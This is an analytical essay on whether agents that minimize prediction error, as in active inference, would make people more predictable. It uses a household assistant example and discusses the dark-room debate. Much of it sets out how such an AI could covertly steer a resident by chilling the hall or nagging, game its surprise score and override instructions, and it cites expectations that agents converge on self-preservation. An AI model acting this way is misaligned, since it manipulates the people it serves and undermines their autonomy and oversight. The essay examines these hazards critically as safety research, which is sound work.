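# Whether agents that minimize prediction error would make people and their surroundings more predictable

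## Surprise, prediction error and what counts as predictable

Surprise minimization is an account of how both animals and machines behave, in which an agent predicts what it will observe next, then learns and acts so that its observations rarely differ much from the prediction. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, built a general theory of the brain on this idea, and other researchers have since used it to design artificial agents. Such an agent can reduce its surprise by learning to predict the world as it is or by changing the world to make it easier to predict. An agent that is good at keeping its surprise low might therefore make the people around it, and the places they live in, more regular.

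Whether agents that minimize prediction error would make people and their surroundings more predictable, and whether anyone should mind, depends a lot on what "surprise" and "predictable" mean. The technical sense of "surprise" differs from its everyday one, and "predictable" has several senses that are easy to confuse.

### Surprise, entropy and the gap between them

The surprise (or surprisal) of an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability that an agent's model gave it. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, write it as −log p(o). In base 2, surprise is measured in bits. Heads on a coin that the model treats as fair has 1 bit of surprise, an outcome given a probability of one in a hundred has about 6.6 bits, and an outcome considered certain has none. This quantity differs from the feeling of surprise. Friston, Thornton and Clark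 (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, give the example of a pink elephant in a room, which would astonish anyone who saw it, even though "pink elephant" may be the interpretation of the sensory data that leaves the least surprise in the technical sense.

Entropy is the average surprise that remains for an observer who knows the true probabilities, so it measures how varied the outcomes are. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

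Most observers do not know the true probabilities. Let p(x) be the true probability of each outcome and q(x) the probability in the observer's model. The observer's average surprise is the sum of p(x) log 1/q(x) over all outcomes. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) inside the logarithm splits that sum in two:

Σ p(x) log 1/q(x) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x) + Σ p(x) log p(x)/q(x)

The sum just after the equals sign is the entropy. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's probabilities lie from the true ones; it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. In words:

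expected surprise = entropy of the outcomes + the gap between the true probabilities and the model's

The left-hand side is the cross-entropy loss that engineers train language models to reduce. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes it as the average length of the message needed to report outcomes in a code designed for the model's probabilities. The gap is then the extra length that comes from using the wrong code.

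Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI applied the identity in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). They trained models of many sizes on images, video and mathematics, and found that the loss fell smoothly towards a constant as the models grew. They interpreted the constant ("irreducible loss") as an estimate of the data's entropy and the remainder ("reducible loss") as an estimate of the gap. For photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the constant was about 3.1 nats per colour value (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and their fitted curve puts the loss of a billion-parameter model only about 0.02 nats above it. For language, they could not meaningfully estimate the constant, even from the largest models of the day.

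A model that only looks at photographs has to take the entropy as it finds it. An agent that acts does not.

### Learning and steering, with numbers

A commuter takes the bus to work on 90% of days and cycles on the other 10%, and an agent has to predict which. The agent's model starts at 50/50, so its surprise is exactly 1 bit every morning, whatever the commuter does. The entropy of the commuter's choice accounts for 0.47 of that bit, and the other 0.53 is error that learning can remove. Once the model reaches 90/10, further learning can't reduce the average surprise below 0.47 bits.

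If the agent then makes cycling so inconvenient that the commuter rides only one day in a hundred, expected surprise drops again, and it drops further once the agent updates its model to match the new habit.

| Situation | True split | Model's split | Expected surprise (bits) | Entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90/10 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| After learning | 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
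| After steering | 99/1 | 90/10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| After learning again | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Learning narrows the gap between the model and the world. Steering lowers the entropy, and it can also narrow the gap by bringing the world closer to what the model already predicts. The same distinction appears in research on deployed forecasting models. *Performative Prediction* (2023) treats learning and steering as two ways to predict well, and Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

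An agent whose model stays at 50/50 gains nothing by steering, because both outcomes carry 1 bit of surprise. It gains only if its model favors one outcome or will come to do so, which means learning can create the incentive to steer. Under a fixed model, each outcome has a fixed surprise, so expected surprise is lowest when the outcome the model rates likeliest happens every time. For example, an agent whose model gives 60/40 averages 0.97 bits in a world that splits 60/40, but 0.74 bits in a world where the likelier outcome always occurs. Steering to minimize expected surprise therefore makes the likelier outcome more frequent than the model predicts.

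### Free energy and active inference

Agents rarely observe the things they need to know about. A generative model is an agent's probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce its observations. In Da Costa and colleagues' example, an agent feels warmth on its temperature receptors, and the hidden cause is the temperature of a nearby heat source. Computing the surprise of that warmth exactly would require summing its probability over every possible cause, which is infeasible for a complex model.

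Variational free energy is a substitute for surprise that the agent can often compute, at least approximately. It equals the surprise plus a KL divergence between the agent's current beliefs about the cause of an observation and the beliefs given by Bayes' rule. Since the divergence is never negative, free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Suppose that, under the agent's model, a stove is equally likely to be lit or unlit, and the probability of feeling warmth is 0.8 if it is lit and 0.2 if it is not. The overall probability of warmth is then one half, so when the agent feels warmth, the surprise is 1 bit. If the agent keeps even odds on the stove being lit, its free energy is 1.32 bits. If it follows Bayes' rule and becomes 80% confident that the stove is lit, free energy falls to its minimum of 1 bit.

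The surprise itself did not change. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) argues that minimizing free energy generally lowers only the bound on surprise, contrary to the common statement that it minimizes surprise. To lower the surprise, the agent has to revise the model or obtain different observations.

Much of this is older than Friston's theory. Friston and colleagues trace it to Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century account of perception as unconscious inference, and to work in machine learning in the 1990s by Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan and others. The free-energy principle added the claim that action should lower free energy as well. The motivation was biological. A living thing survives only while its temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions stay within narrow bounds, and Friston proposed that organisms keep them there by avoiding observations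 that would be improbable for a creature of their kind.

In active inference, the resulting theory of behaviour and a way of building agents, perception and action both serve to keep free energy low. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley, 2015) illustrates this with an arm. If an agent predicts that its arm will move left and the arm stays still, it can change the prediction or contract the muscles to move the arm. We ordinarily think of revising predictions and acting on intentions, but the theory treats both in the same mathematical way, and an agent may do some of each. When such an agent plans ahead, it ranks its options by expected free energy, a score that combines how well the expected outcomes match its preferences with how much information it expects to gain.

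### Avoiding, and what preferences change

The identity concerns what the agent observes, so a third option is to stop observing. If the agent shuts its eyes each morning, its input becomes constant and its surprise falls to zero, while the commuter cycles as often as before. A milder form of avoidance is to choose coarser questions. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) gives an example from social science, where predicting whether somebody will have a child carries a different amount of irreducible error from predicting when they will have one.

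Critics of Friston's theory object that if organisms minimize surprise, they should avoid it by finding a dark, quiet room and staying there. Friston, Thornton and Clark wrote their paper on this "dark-room problem" as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist answers that surprise depends on the organism's model as well as on its input. A dark room gives monotonous input, but a human's model assigns low probability to spending days in the dark without food, so the room is surprising to a human. It is not surprising to an animal that evolved in caves. The information theorist is not wholly satisfied, and the complaint has some force. Almost any behaviour counts as minimizing surprise if there are no limits on what the model may contain, but if the model is allowed no content at all, the theory again predicts that organisms will stay in the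 dark room.

The designer of an artificial agent has to specify its prior preferences, a probability distribution over the outcomes it should bring about. Outcomes that the designer wants get high probability and so carry little surprise. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) say in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* that "surprise" here means both unexpected and undesirable. A person with a body temperature of 35°C is surprised in this sense and has a motive to warm up.

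It is therefore essential to ask which probabilities a given surprise is measured against. For example, a heating controller might forecast a 90% probability that the flat will be freezing by midnight, while its prior preferences give that outcome 1%. A freezing flat would then carry 0.15 bits of surprise against the forecast and 6.6 bits against the preferences. An agent that lowers surprise against its forecast has a reason to reduce variation as such, wherever it encounters it. If the agent instead lowers surprise against fixed preferences, it has a reason to reduce departures from whatever its designer specified, and it may leave a highly predictable situation because that situation is bad. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same distinction: without preferences, minimum free energy amounts to an accurate understanding of what causes the input, and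 with preferences it amounts to getting the preferred input.

Even when an agent has preferences, its behavior depends on the formula used to score plans. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, score a plan by the KL divergence between the outcomes it is likely to produce and the outcomes the agent prefers. By the identity above, that divergence is expected surprise minus entropy. Subtracting entropy removes the overshoot, so an agent with a 60/40 preference does best by producing a 60/40 mixture.

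### Senses of "predictable"

The claim that an agent would make people more predictable can mean several things, and some of them are harmless.

How predictable a person is depends on what the predictor knows. Suppose a commuter cycles exactly when the weather forecast is dry. The choice looks like a biased coin flip to an agent without the forecast, but an agent with it can predict the choice with certainty. Yan and Rahal argue that statements about predictability depend entirely on the information available, and that nobody can tell from current errors how much of the error is permanent. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) examines whether social forecasts fall short because of inadequate data and methods or because the phenomenon itself is partly unpredictable. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates uncertainty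 that further context would resolve (a factual question that a search could settle) from uncertainty that no context removes (what makes a good poem). So the entropy in the identity is always entropy given what the agent can observe. An agent can lower it by gathering more data about people, which may reduce their privacy but need not change how they live.

Behaviour can also become predictable without any change in preferences. If a canteen serves only one dish, lunch is easy to predict, even though the diners may still want different things. Changing what they want would produce the same lunches, but it would be a different kind of interference. Murray-Smith and colleagues make a related distinction by dividing a computer user's freedom into diverse ends (many preferred states within reach) and diverse means (many ways of reaching them). An agent could reduce either one without reducing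 the other.

Predictability can also differ between individuals and the population. If 50 of 100 commuters always cycle and the other 50 never do, an observer who cannot tell them apart faces 1 bit of surprise per commuter, while an observer who knows each of them faces none. If all 100 instead decide by tossing a fair coin every morning, each one is as unpredictable as a two-way choice can be, yet the number of cyclists will fall between 40 and 60 on about 96% of days. An agent with a separate, well-trained model of each person can therefore reduce its prediction error by making each of them more regular but not by making them alike, whereas an agent with a single model for everybody can reduce its error by making them alike.

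The distinction that causes the most trouble in practice is between understanding people better and making them vary less. An agent's expected surprise about the commuter could fall from 1 bit to 0.47 in either way. The commuter may have taken the bus nine days in ten all along, and the model, which started at 50/50, learned this. Or the commuter may have split the days evenly, as the model predicted, until the agent made cycling awkward, the split became 90/10 and the model adjusted. The figures are the same in both cases, though only in the second did the agent change how the commuter travels, removing about half the variety. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, note that a marked change in a system's predictability often signals a change in the system or its surroundings, as when a natural disaster alters the predictability of people's movements. But the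 signal doesn't identify the cause, which requires some idea of how the commuter would have travelled had the agent never acted.

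## The argument that surprise-minimizing agents would make people more predictable

The worry that surprise-minimizing agents would make people more regular, to their cost, rests on six premises:

1. The agent acts to lower its expected surprise.
2. People are a large source of that surprise.
3. The agent can influence what people do.
4. Influencing people is sometimes cheaper than modelling them.
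5. Nothing else in the agent's objective counts against influencing them.
6. The resulting predictability would be bad for them.

The first five concern how a particular agent works and where it operates, so an engineer could check them against a design. The last is a judgement about what is good for people.

Suppose an assistant program runs the heating, lights and speakers in a one-person flat and reads a sensor on the front door. The resident goes for a walk on half of all evenings. If the assistant forecasts 50/50, it has 1 bit of surprise every evening, which it can reduce in three ways. It can learn that the walks depend on the weather. (Suppose half of all evenings are dry, and the resident goes out on 90% of dry evenings but only 10% of wet ones.) It can stop reading the door sensor. Or it can discourage walking, perhaps by remarking on the cold and starting a film after dinner, until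 the resident stays in on 90% of evenings.

| What the assistant does | Surprise over 100 evenings (bits) | Evenings with a walk |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps forecasting 50/50 | 100 | 50 |
| Learns how the walks follow the weather | 53 | 50 |
| Discourages walks and learns the new habit | 51 | 10 |
| Stops reading the sensor | 0 | 50 |

The two middle figures include the surprise from the assistant's learning period, if it starts with no idea how often the resident goes out. They differ by about three bits because the weather pattern has two rates to estimate (one for dry evenings, one for wet) and the discouraged habit has only one. The gap is small enough that the price of a weather forecast or the effort of nagging could determine whether the assistant learns the weather pattern or discourages the walks. Discouraging them would take away four-fifths of the resident's walks, a loss that the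 surprise score does not include.

The argument assumes an agent that chooses its actions by their effect on its surprise. Training a system to predict well does not by itself produce such an agent. For example, a weather model may be trained to reduce its error on old records, but nothing it does can change those records.

### The dark-room problem

The assistant that stops looking has the best score in the table, which is a household version of the dark-room problem. This is the harmless outcome for the resident, but it is a problem for a theory of animal behaviour, because animals forage, play and explore. In the dialogue by Friston and colleagues, the physicist replies that a dark room, despite its low entropy, is surprising to a creature whose model predicts food and company.

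The psychologists Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, doubted that this was enough. They first addressed the reply that anybody in the room would get hungry and leave. Hunger in an empty room is easy to predict, and they quote the philosopher Colin Klein on how it would progress: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". An agent that aimed only to avoid prediction error would have no reason to leave if it starved as it predicted.

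The remaining proposal is that creatures make predictions about themselves, such as "I don't linger in dark rooms", and act to make them true. Sun and Firestone accept that this would explain why a creature leaves a dark room, but object that it would explain any other behaviour just as easily. By the same reasoning, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without any reward, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it explained nothing, and Sun and Firestone think the same is true of self-prediction.

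They also raise a puzzle that matters more for artificial agents, which is why an agent that minimizes prediction error would act at all. If a thirsty person predicts drinking but isn't drinking, the prediction doesn't match the world. Drinking removes the mismatch, but so does predicting thirst instead, which is often easier than finding water. People on a religious fast or a hunger strike do seem to revise the prediction that they will drink when thirsty, which counts against the reply that some predictions cannot be revised.

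Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, replied that brains hold optimistic predictions with a confidence that the evidence does not yet warrant. In a famine, the body goes on predicting adequate blood sugar, and the standing error drives the search for food. Their technical term for this confidence is precision, and it determines whether a mismatch leads to action or to a change of mind. A hunger striker has temporarily given an ideological expectation more precision than the signals from the stomach. A child who expects to be brilliant at maths and keeps failing lets the expectation go, so that something that worked like a goal turns into an ordinary belief. On their account, the theory makes testable predictions once somebody has specified the organism, its starting expectations and its niche. (In a separate reply, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious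 Inferences*, argued that minimizing error over the long run makes an agent curious.)

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone answered by supposing that the room has a thermostat and an intravenous drip with the right electrolytes, so that every bodily expectation is met. They call this the Homeostatic Room and doubt that anyone would stay. One can add optimistic expectations about friends and hikes to the theory, but what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants. An ascetic's optimistic forecast, for example, is a day of solitary meditation. The theory had promised to do without desires, but this brings them back as optimistic expectations. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, agrees that the theory has too few concepts to account for motivation, since it leaves out desires, drives and reward signals.

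Sun and Firestone's second objection is about steering people's behavior, although they do not present it that way. Someone going out for the night predicts that they will drink too much and asks friends to keep watch. If people act to make their predictions come true, this prediction should lead the person to drink more. The friends now expect heavy drinking too, so they should encourage it to reduce their own prediction error. Real friends don't do this, which Sun and Firestone take as evidence against the theory that minds minimize prediction error. It is good evidence if the theory cannot distinguish predictions to fulfill from predictions to prevent. An engineer could still build a machine that encourages people to do what it predicts.

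### What changes when a designer chooses the expectations

*The Problems with Prediction* splits the dark-room problem into three objections. The first is that a surprise minimizer should avoid stimulation altogether. The second is that even if a suitable model prevents this, the creature should still play and explore too little. The third is that if evolved expectations are brought in to explain the missing behaviour, the theory risks fitting every possible case. This last objection is serious for a science of animals, because nobody can identify an animal's expectations independently of its behaviour. It hardly applies to an artefact whose designer has written its expectations down, because one can then work out how they would make it behave, even if they are foolish.

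The information theorist in Friston and colleagues' dialogue illustrates how much a surprise-minimizing agent's behavior depends on the way it calculates probabilities. He imagines four camera robots, or "cambots", sent to film a football match. All four minimize surprise and see the same patch of pink pixels, but each calculates probabilities differently. The first relies on how light falls on solid objects, finds the patch mildly improbable, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second relies on the statistics of the image itself, finds blobs unsurprising, and does nothing. The third expects texture, so it wanders off to a back room and ends up facing a tartan flag. The fourth uses knowledge of football, recognizes the patch as a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

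The physicist answers that evolution, or a cambot designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy. That doesn't seem to follow for a designer. Someone who wants a recording of the match will judge the cambots by their footage, and a cambot can have very little surprise while filming a flag instead of the match. The philosopher in the dialogue similarly argues that someone has to specify the job and the period to average over before we can tell which model has the lowest average.

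The obvious way to fix the household assistant is to make a blank sensor reading undesirable. Suppose the designer's prior preferences give 89% to "resident in", 10% to "resident out" and 1% to a blank reading. A blank reading then carries 6.6 bits of surprise, "resident in" 0.17 bits and "resident out" 3.3 bits. Switching off the sensor is now the worst option, which solves the dark-room problem. But a resident who walks on half of all evenings gives the assistant an average of 1.7 bits of surprise a night, while one who never goes out would give it 0.17. The fix has removed the option that left the resident alone, and with these particular numbers it also gives the assistant a motive to keep the resident at home. Had the designer divided the 99% evenly between "in" and "out", the assistant would still keep watching but would gain nothing by keeping the resident at home.

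The dark-room debate is about where an agent goes, while the worry here is about what it does to its surroundings. The four cambots move, look elsewhere or sit still, and none interferes with the match on purpose. One could imagine a fifth that uses a loudspeaker to clear the stadium because an empty pitch is easy to predict. A proof that cambots always stay near the action would not rule this out. Likewise, the fact that animals leave dark rooms is weak evidence that they don't change their surroundings.

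Organisms rearrange a good deal of their environment and then live with the result, as birds do with nests and beavers with dams. Biologists call this niche construction. Murray-Smith and colleagues describe it as effort made now to make one's future surroundings simpler, more predictable and easier to control, and their examples from computing include grouping documents on a desktop. *Trust as Extended Control* (2021), which applies active inference to people working with robots, similarly describes action in general as changing a system's dynamics so that the system becomes more predictable to the agent. Humans have gone further than other species. The philosopher in Friston and colleagues' dialogue observes that human minds mature inside a "legacy of stacked designer environments" left by earlier generations.

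Niche construction therefore makes steering look normal, which supports the worry but also makes it somewhat less alarming. Someone who hangs the keys on the same hook every night makes their location more predictable, and nobody is worse off. The household assistant is different because it would be making a person more predictable.

### People as a source of surprise, and the cost of modelling them

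The share of an agent's surprise that comes from people depends on what its sensors observe. For a wind turbine controller in an empty field, most surprise comes from the wind. For an agent monitoring a flat, most comes from the resident, because the furniture stays put and the boiler follows a timer.

People are also hard to model because of how they interact. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, point out that, unlike objects, agents can affect one another at a distance. A model of two people therefore has more possible dependencies than a model of two chairs. People also model whatever is modelling them. The physicist in the dark-room dialogue notes that a model of another person has to include that person's model of oneself, and so on without end, so any physical brain must stop after a few steps. Murray-Smith and colleagues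 describe levels of such mutual modelling between a user and a computer. At one level, the user works out from the computer's actions what information it has about them. A resident who notices that the assistant predicts a walk on every dry evening may stay in to see how it responds.

A system can influence people with simple equipment. Murray-Smith and colleagues list the actions an interactive system can take: changing a display, making a sound, sending a vibration, and adjusting the lights, heating or air conditioning. They also mention stigmergy, in which one agent arranges the environment to prompt another to behave in a particular way. An assistant could discourage a resident from going out, without arguing against it, by warming the living room at seven and leaving the hall cold and dark. Whether this would cut the resident's walks from fifty to ten would have to be tested, and the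 answer surely varies between residents.

The claim that steering people sometimes takes less effort than modelling them is the least familiar of the six, but Murray-Smith and colleagues present something very close to it as an advantage of active inference. They consider the objection that people are too complex and changeable to simulate. They answer that an active inference system does not need a complete model of a person, because two such agents will bring their joint behaviour into a "mutually predictable region", where neither has to model a wide range of unusual behaviour accurately. The proposal is theoretical and has no implementation, and both sides are meant to adjust. People who have learned to address a voice assistant in short, flat commands have already made this kind of adjustment. It is convenient for simple tasks such as setting a timer, but they have stopped saying some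 of the things they might have said, so the assistant does not need to be able to understand those things.

In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) studied the dark room with a simulated agent and attributed the paradox mainly to an old assumption in cognitive science that agents must have accurate models of the world. If an agent can keep its surprise low without an accurate model, designers cannot rely on a need for accuracy to make it study people instead of shaping them.

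Klein makes another relevant point in his letter, though for a different purpose. He argues that brains that only react to errors would be too slow when a lion approaches. He cites two cyberneticists, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, for the view that correcting errors after they occur is an inferior way to regulate anything, and that better regulators act pre-emptively. An assistant designed on that advice would act before the resident reached for a coat.

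However, the table at the start shows that learning can take very few bits. An assistant that already has the weather forecast uses only about 6 bits to estimate the two rates, and saves about 47 bits over the hundred evenings. Trying to influence the resident can also increase the assistant's surprise, since a resident who feels nagged may unplug the speaker, which the assistant presumably wouldn't expect. So the case for steering people is weak wherever their behavior has a regularity and the agent has enough data to find it.

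The argument is stronger for surprise that learning can't remove. When the assistant knows all about the weather, it still has 0.47 bits of surprise each evening, because the resident occasionally walks in the rain or stays home on a dry evening. If nothing the assistant can observe explains those exceptions, it can reduce this surprise only by steering the resident or paying less attention. It could steer more subtly than by keeping the resident indoors, by encouraging a walk on every dry evening and discouraging one on every wet evening. The resident would still go out on fifty evenings in a hundred, so a check on the total number of walks would not detect the change, but the resident would no longer go out in the rain or stay home on a dry evening on a whim.

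### Whether anything in the objective counts against steering

Minimizing prediction error leaves open what an agent will try to bring about until somebody supplies the predictions. But several proposals for safer AI rely on some version of the hope that an agent devoted to predicting people would respect them, or at least have no strange goals of its own.

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) compares active inference with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize a reward. It argues that any reinforcement learning agent that satisfies the theory's descriptive assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some suitable set of predictions and preferences. The paper also calls active inference "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making", on the grounds that its agents avoid risk, which matters in applications such as robot-assisted surgery.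 The first claim is hard to reconcile with safety by design. If the framework is general enough to describe nearly any reward-seeking agent, it also describes dangerous ones, so an agent's safety must depend on its particular preferences and predictions.

Da Costa and colleagues trace the agent's caution to the "risk" term in expected free energy, which is the KL divergence from the outcomes the agent predicts to the outcomes it prefers. This term grows quickly when a plan leads to outcomes that the preferences rate as very unlikely, so the agent avoids them. Another term, "ambiguity", gives the agent a reason to ask questions when it is unsure what a person wants. Both features would be welcome in a surgical robot, but the agent is cautious about departures from its preferred outcomes, whatever those are. For the assistant whose preferences are 89% in, 10% out and 1% blank, the risk is about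 0.75 bits a night if the resident walks on half of all evenings. It falls to almost nothing if the resident walks on one evening in ten, so the assistant would discourage walks until they were about that infrequent.

An assistant could come to prefer that its resident stay at home, even though no sensible designer would choose that preference, because active inference agents can learn their preferences from data. Murray-Smith and colleagues mention several methods for this, including Pepper, in which an agent develops preferences by interacting with its environment and then acts to satisfy them, without an external reward signal. Suppose the assistant forms its preferences in January, when the resident goes out one evening in ten, and by May the resident is going out more often. An ordinary forecasting system would update its forecast, but an agent that has turned January's frequencies into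 preferences has a reason to get the resident to go out less again.

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, makes the boldest safety claim. Wen proposes a hierarchy of agents built from language models, which would state their beliefs and preferences in plain English and inherit human values from the top of the hierarchy. According to Wen, such agents would be naturally risk-averse, responsive to correction, and have an "innate drive" to maintain "a stable, predictable world model". But an agent can keep its model stable either by making it good enough that events rarely overturn it, or by preventing most of the events that would, and Wen's phrase does not distinguish between the two. Wen regards the drive to minimize surprise as a protection against the way reward-seeking agents game their rewards, but an agent would game a surprise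 score by steering the resident toward predictable behavior.

Wen acknowledges other hazards. The framework is conceptual, and Wen expects its agents to converge on preserving themselves, managing their resources carefully and building reputations they can use to bargain for more. The paper therefore recommends watching for survival strategies among agents that are about to be phased out. As safeguards, Wen proposes readable preferences and an auditable record of each agent's free energy. Readable preferences would help, because people would more easily notice the problem with "the resident should usually be at home" than with the same preference written as 0.89. The audit would help less, since an assistant that had successfully discouraged walking would show low free energy. Wen also cites the researcher Beren Millidge for a more modest benefit, that a Bayesian view of action may teach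 designers to calibrate uncertainty and so avoid pushing a badly specified goal too far. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than that the agents would be inherently safe.

Da Costa and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, in which an agent infers another agent's model of the world, including its preferences, and then acts to fulfil those preferences. An assistant built this way would learn that the resident likes walking and would have a positive reason to leave the door alone. If this worked, the premise that nothing in the objective counts against steering would be false. They acknowledge that agents able to represent others whose models differ from their own had not yet been developed. Understanding a person also doesn't guarantee goodwill toward them. A competitor can use a good model of someone to manipulate or deceive them, and even a benevolent agent might find that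 a white lie serves a person's well-being.

They also cite simulations in which populations come to share a single model and a single set of preferences, possibly over evolutionary time, with empathy as a by-product. Shared expectations are only partly reassuring in a household, because the assistant may have learned the resident's expectations or the resident may have drifted towards the assistant's. If millions of residents drifted towards the same assistant, they would end up resembling one another.

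A designer can also penalize steering directly. Da Costa and colleagues point to existing proposals that penalize actions with large or irreversible effects, which they see as related to the risk aversion of active inference. Such a penalty would discourage an agent from ending the resident's walks, at least if it were sensitive enough to register a hundred small discouragements, each trivial and reversible. But the designer has to add it. The premise is therefore true of an agent that only minimizes surprise, and for an agent with other objectives or penalties it depends on the details.

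### When predictability is good for people

Lower entropy is often a benefit. Traffic rules remove nearly all uncertainty about which side of the road an oncoming car will take, which lets people travel much further. Someone who promises to meet a friend for dinner at six gives up being elsewhere then, but the promise lets the two of them eat together. If a reminder helps a patient remember a tablet on 95% of days instead of 60%, the entropy falls from 0.97 bits a day to 0.29. It falls less, from 1 bit to 0.47, when the resident goes from walking on half of all evenings to walking on a tenth of them. Judging harm by the loss of entropy would therefore mean treating the medicine reminder as more harmful than the resident's change in walking.

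Active inference's own definition of well-being does not separate these cases either. Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being as the logarithm of the probability that the person's own model gives to what they experience, and harm as the negative of that. Harm is thus the person's own surprise, which is a better measure than the assistant's surprise. By this definition, someone who confidently expects to walk every evening is harmed when they find the door locked.

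But a resident might simply expect to go out half the time. Under that model, an evening in and an evening out each carry 1 bit of surprise, so a run of evenings at home doesn't count as additional harm. Once the resident gets used to staying in nine evenings in ten, average surprise drops to 0.47 bits and measured well-being rises. A fuller model of the resident, with expectations about exercise, daylight and company, would capture some of the loss. But those expectations can adapt too, and measured well-being would then recover only because the resident no longer expected anything better.

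The same problem arises with good fortune. *The Problems with Prediction* quotes a challenge from Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who ask whether someone who has been poor all their life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth is so improbable for them. Defenders reply that people also have deeper expectations, such as being fed and having resources, which the ticket would satisfy. That may save the theory as a description of people, but an assistant that has learned only a person's bank statements lacks these expectations and might treat the ticket as an anomaly to correct. The problem is worse for pessimists. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* describes someone whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering, and who may therefore act in ways that bring them about. An assistant that helped this person confirm their model would help cause the failure it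 predicts.

Da Costa and colleagues see part of the danger. In their formal version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, an agent that minimizes human harm learns to obey orders only as far as obedience serves that end, and it would override people's explicit instructions to do what it judged best for them. They conclude that designers should restrict such agents' power to intervene until the agents understand what benefits people better than people do themselves. The restriction is wise, but the condition for lifting it is odd, because knowing better than a resident what is good for the resident's heart would not give an assistant the right to hide the resident's shoes.

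The good cases differ from the bad ones largely in what happens to people's options and who decides. A traffic rule closes off one option (driving on the wrong side) and opens many more. A person chooses to make a promise, and the friend can release them from it. The patient sets up the reminder, can ignore it on any given day and can switch it off. When the assistant chills the hall and talks up the film, the resident loses an option, gets nothing in exchange and has not agreed to anything. Murray-Smith and colleagues note that even welcome help, by relieving people of a task, reduces their freedom with respect to it.

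Some cases remain hard. A resident in the early stages of dementia might ask the assistant to keep the front door locked after dark and to talk them out of leaving. A surprise-minimizing assistant might have chosen the same lock and arguments on its own, and entropy could fall by the same amount. In this case, though, the resident asked for them, and had a good reason. A year later the same resident may stand at the door and ask to be let out, and data from the door sensor won't help the assistant decide which request to honour.

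## Whether valuing information stops an agent from steering people

An agent that only lowers its expected surprise gains nothing from a resident's varied behavior, but an active inference agent does, because resolving uncertainty lowers its expected free energy. An assistant that keeps its resident at home every evening learns nothing about them, so one that doesn't yet understand the resident has a reason to leave them free and watch. On this view, active inference agents would be curious about people and would lose chances to learn by making them more regular.

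Seth and colleagues made the general argument in answer to the dark-room problem. An agent that must keep its prediction error low over a long period has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, even if doing so raises its error for a while, so it leaves the dark room and explores. They admit that this may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry.

Simulated agents that value information do seek it out. A standard test is the T-maze, which has a reward in either the left or the right arm and a cue, away from the direct route, that shows which arm holds it. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, ran 200 episodes with each of several agents. The agents that valued information visited the cue every time and always found the reward. Two agents without an information term never visited the cue and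 found the reward about half the time. However, the agents that valued information left the cue for the reward once they had read it. This is less encouraging for people who are an agent's source of information, because the agent might lose its reason to pay attention to them once it had learned what it needed.

### Two ways to write expected free energy

The information term goes back to a 2015 paper by Karl Friston, Francesco Rigoli and others, *Active Inference and Epistemic Value*. Epistemic value is how much an agent expects a plan to reduce its uncertainty about hidden causes. According to *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024), the 2015 paper was appealing because it put information and preferred outcomes on the same scale.

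Let π be a plan, o the outcomes the agent would observe, and s their hidden causes. Q stands for the agent's predictions, P(o) for its prior preferences, and E for an average over what it predicts under the plan. The expected free energy G is then

G(π) = −E[ln P(o)] − E[KL(Q(s|o,π) ‖ Q(s|π))]

The term −E[ln P(o)] is the expected surprise of the outcomes, given the agent's preferences. The KL divergence measures how far an observation would move the agent's beliefs about the hidden causes, and its average is the expected information gain, or epistemic value. Lower scores are better, so the minus sign on this average makes information a bonus. Da Costa and colleagues divide the bonus into "salience", information about hidden states, and "novelty", information about the parameters of the agent's own model.

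The other standard form is risk plus ambiguity:

G(π) = KL(Q(o|π) ‖ P(o)) + E[H(P(o|s))]

The KL divergence here is the risk term, which makes the agent cautious. H is entropy, and P(o|s) is the probability of each outcome given its hidden cause. Ambiguity is therefore the average uncertainty about outcomes that would remain if the agent knew the cause.

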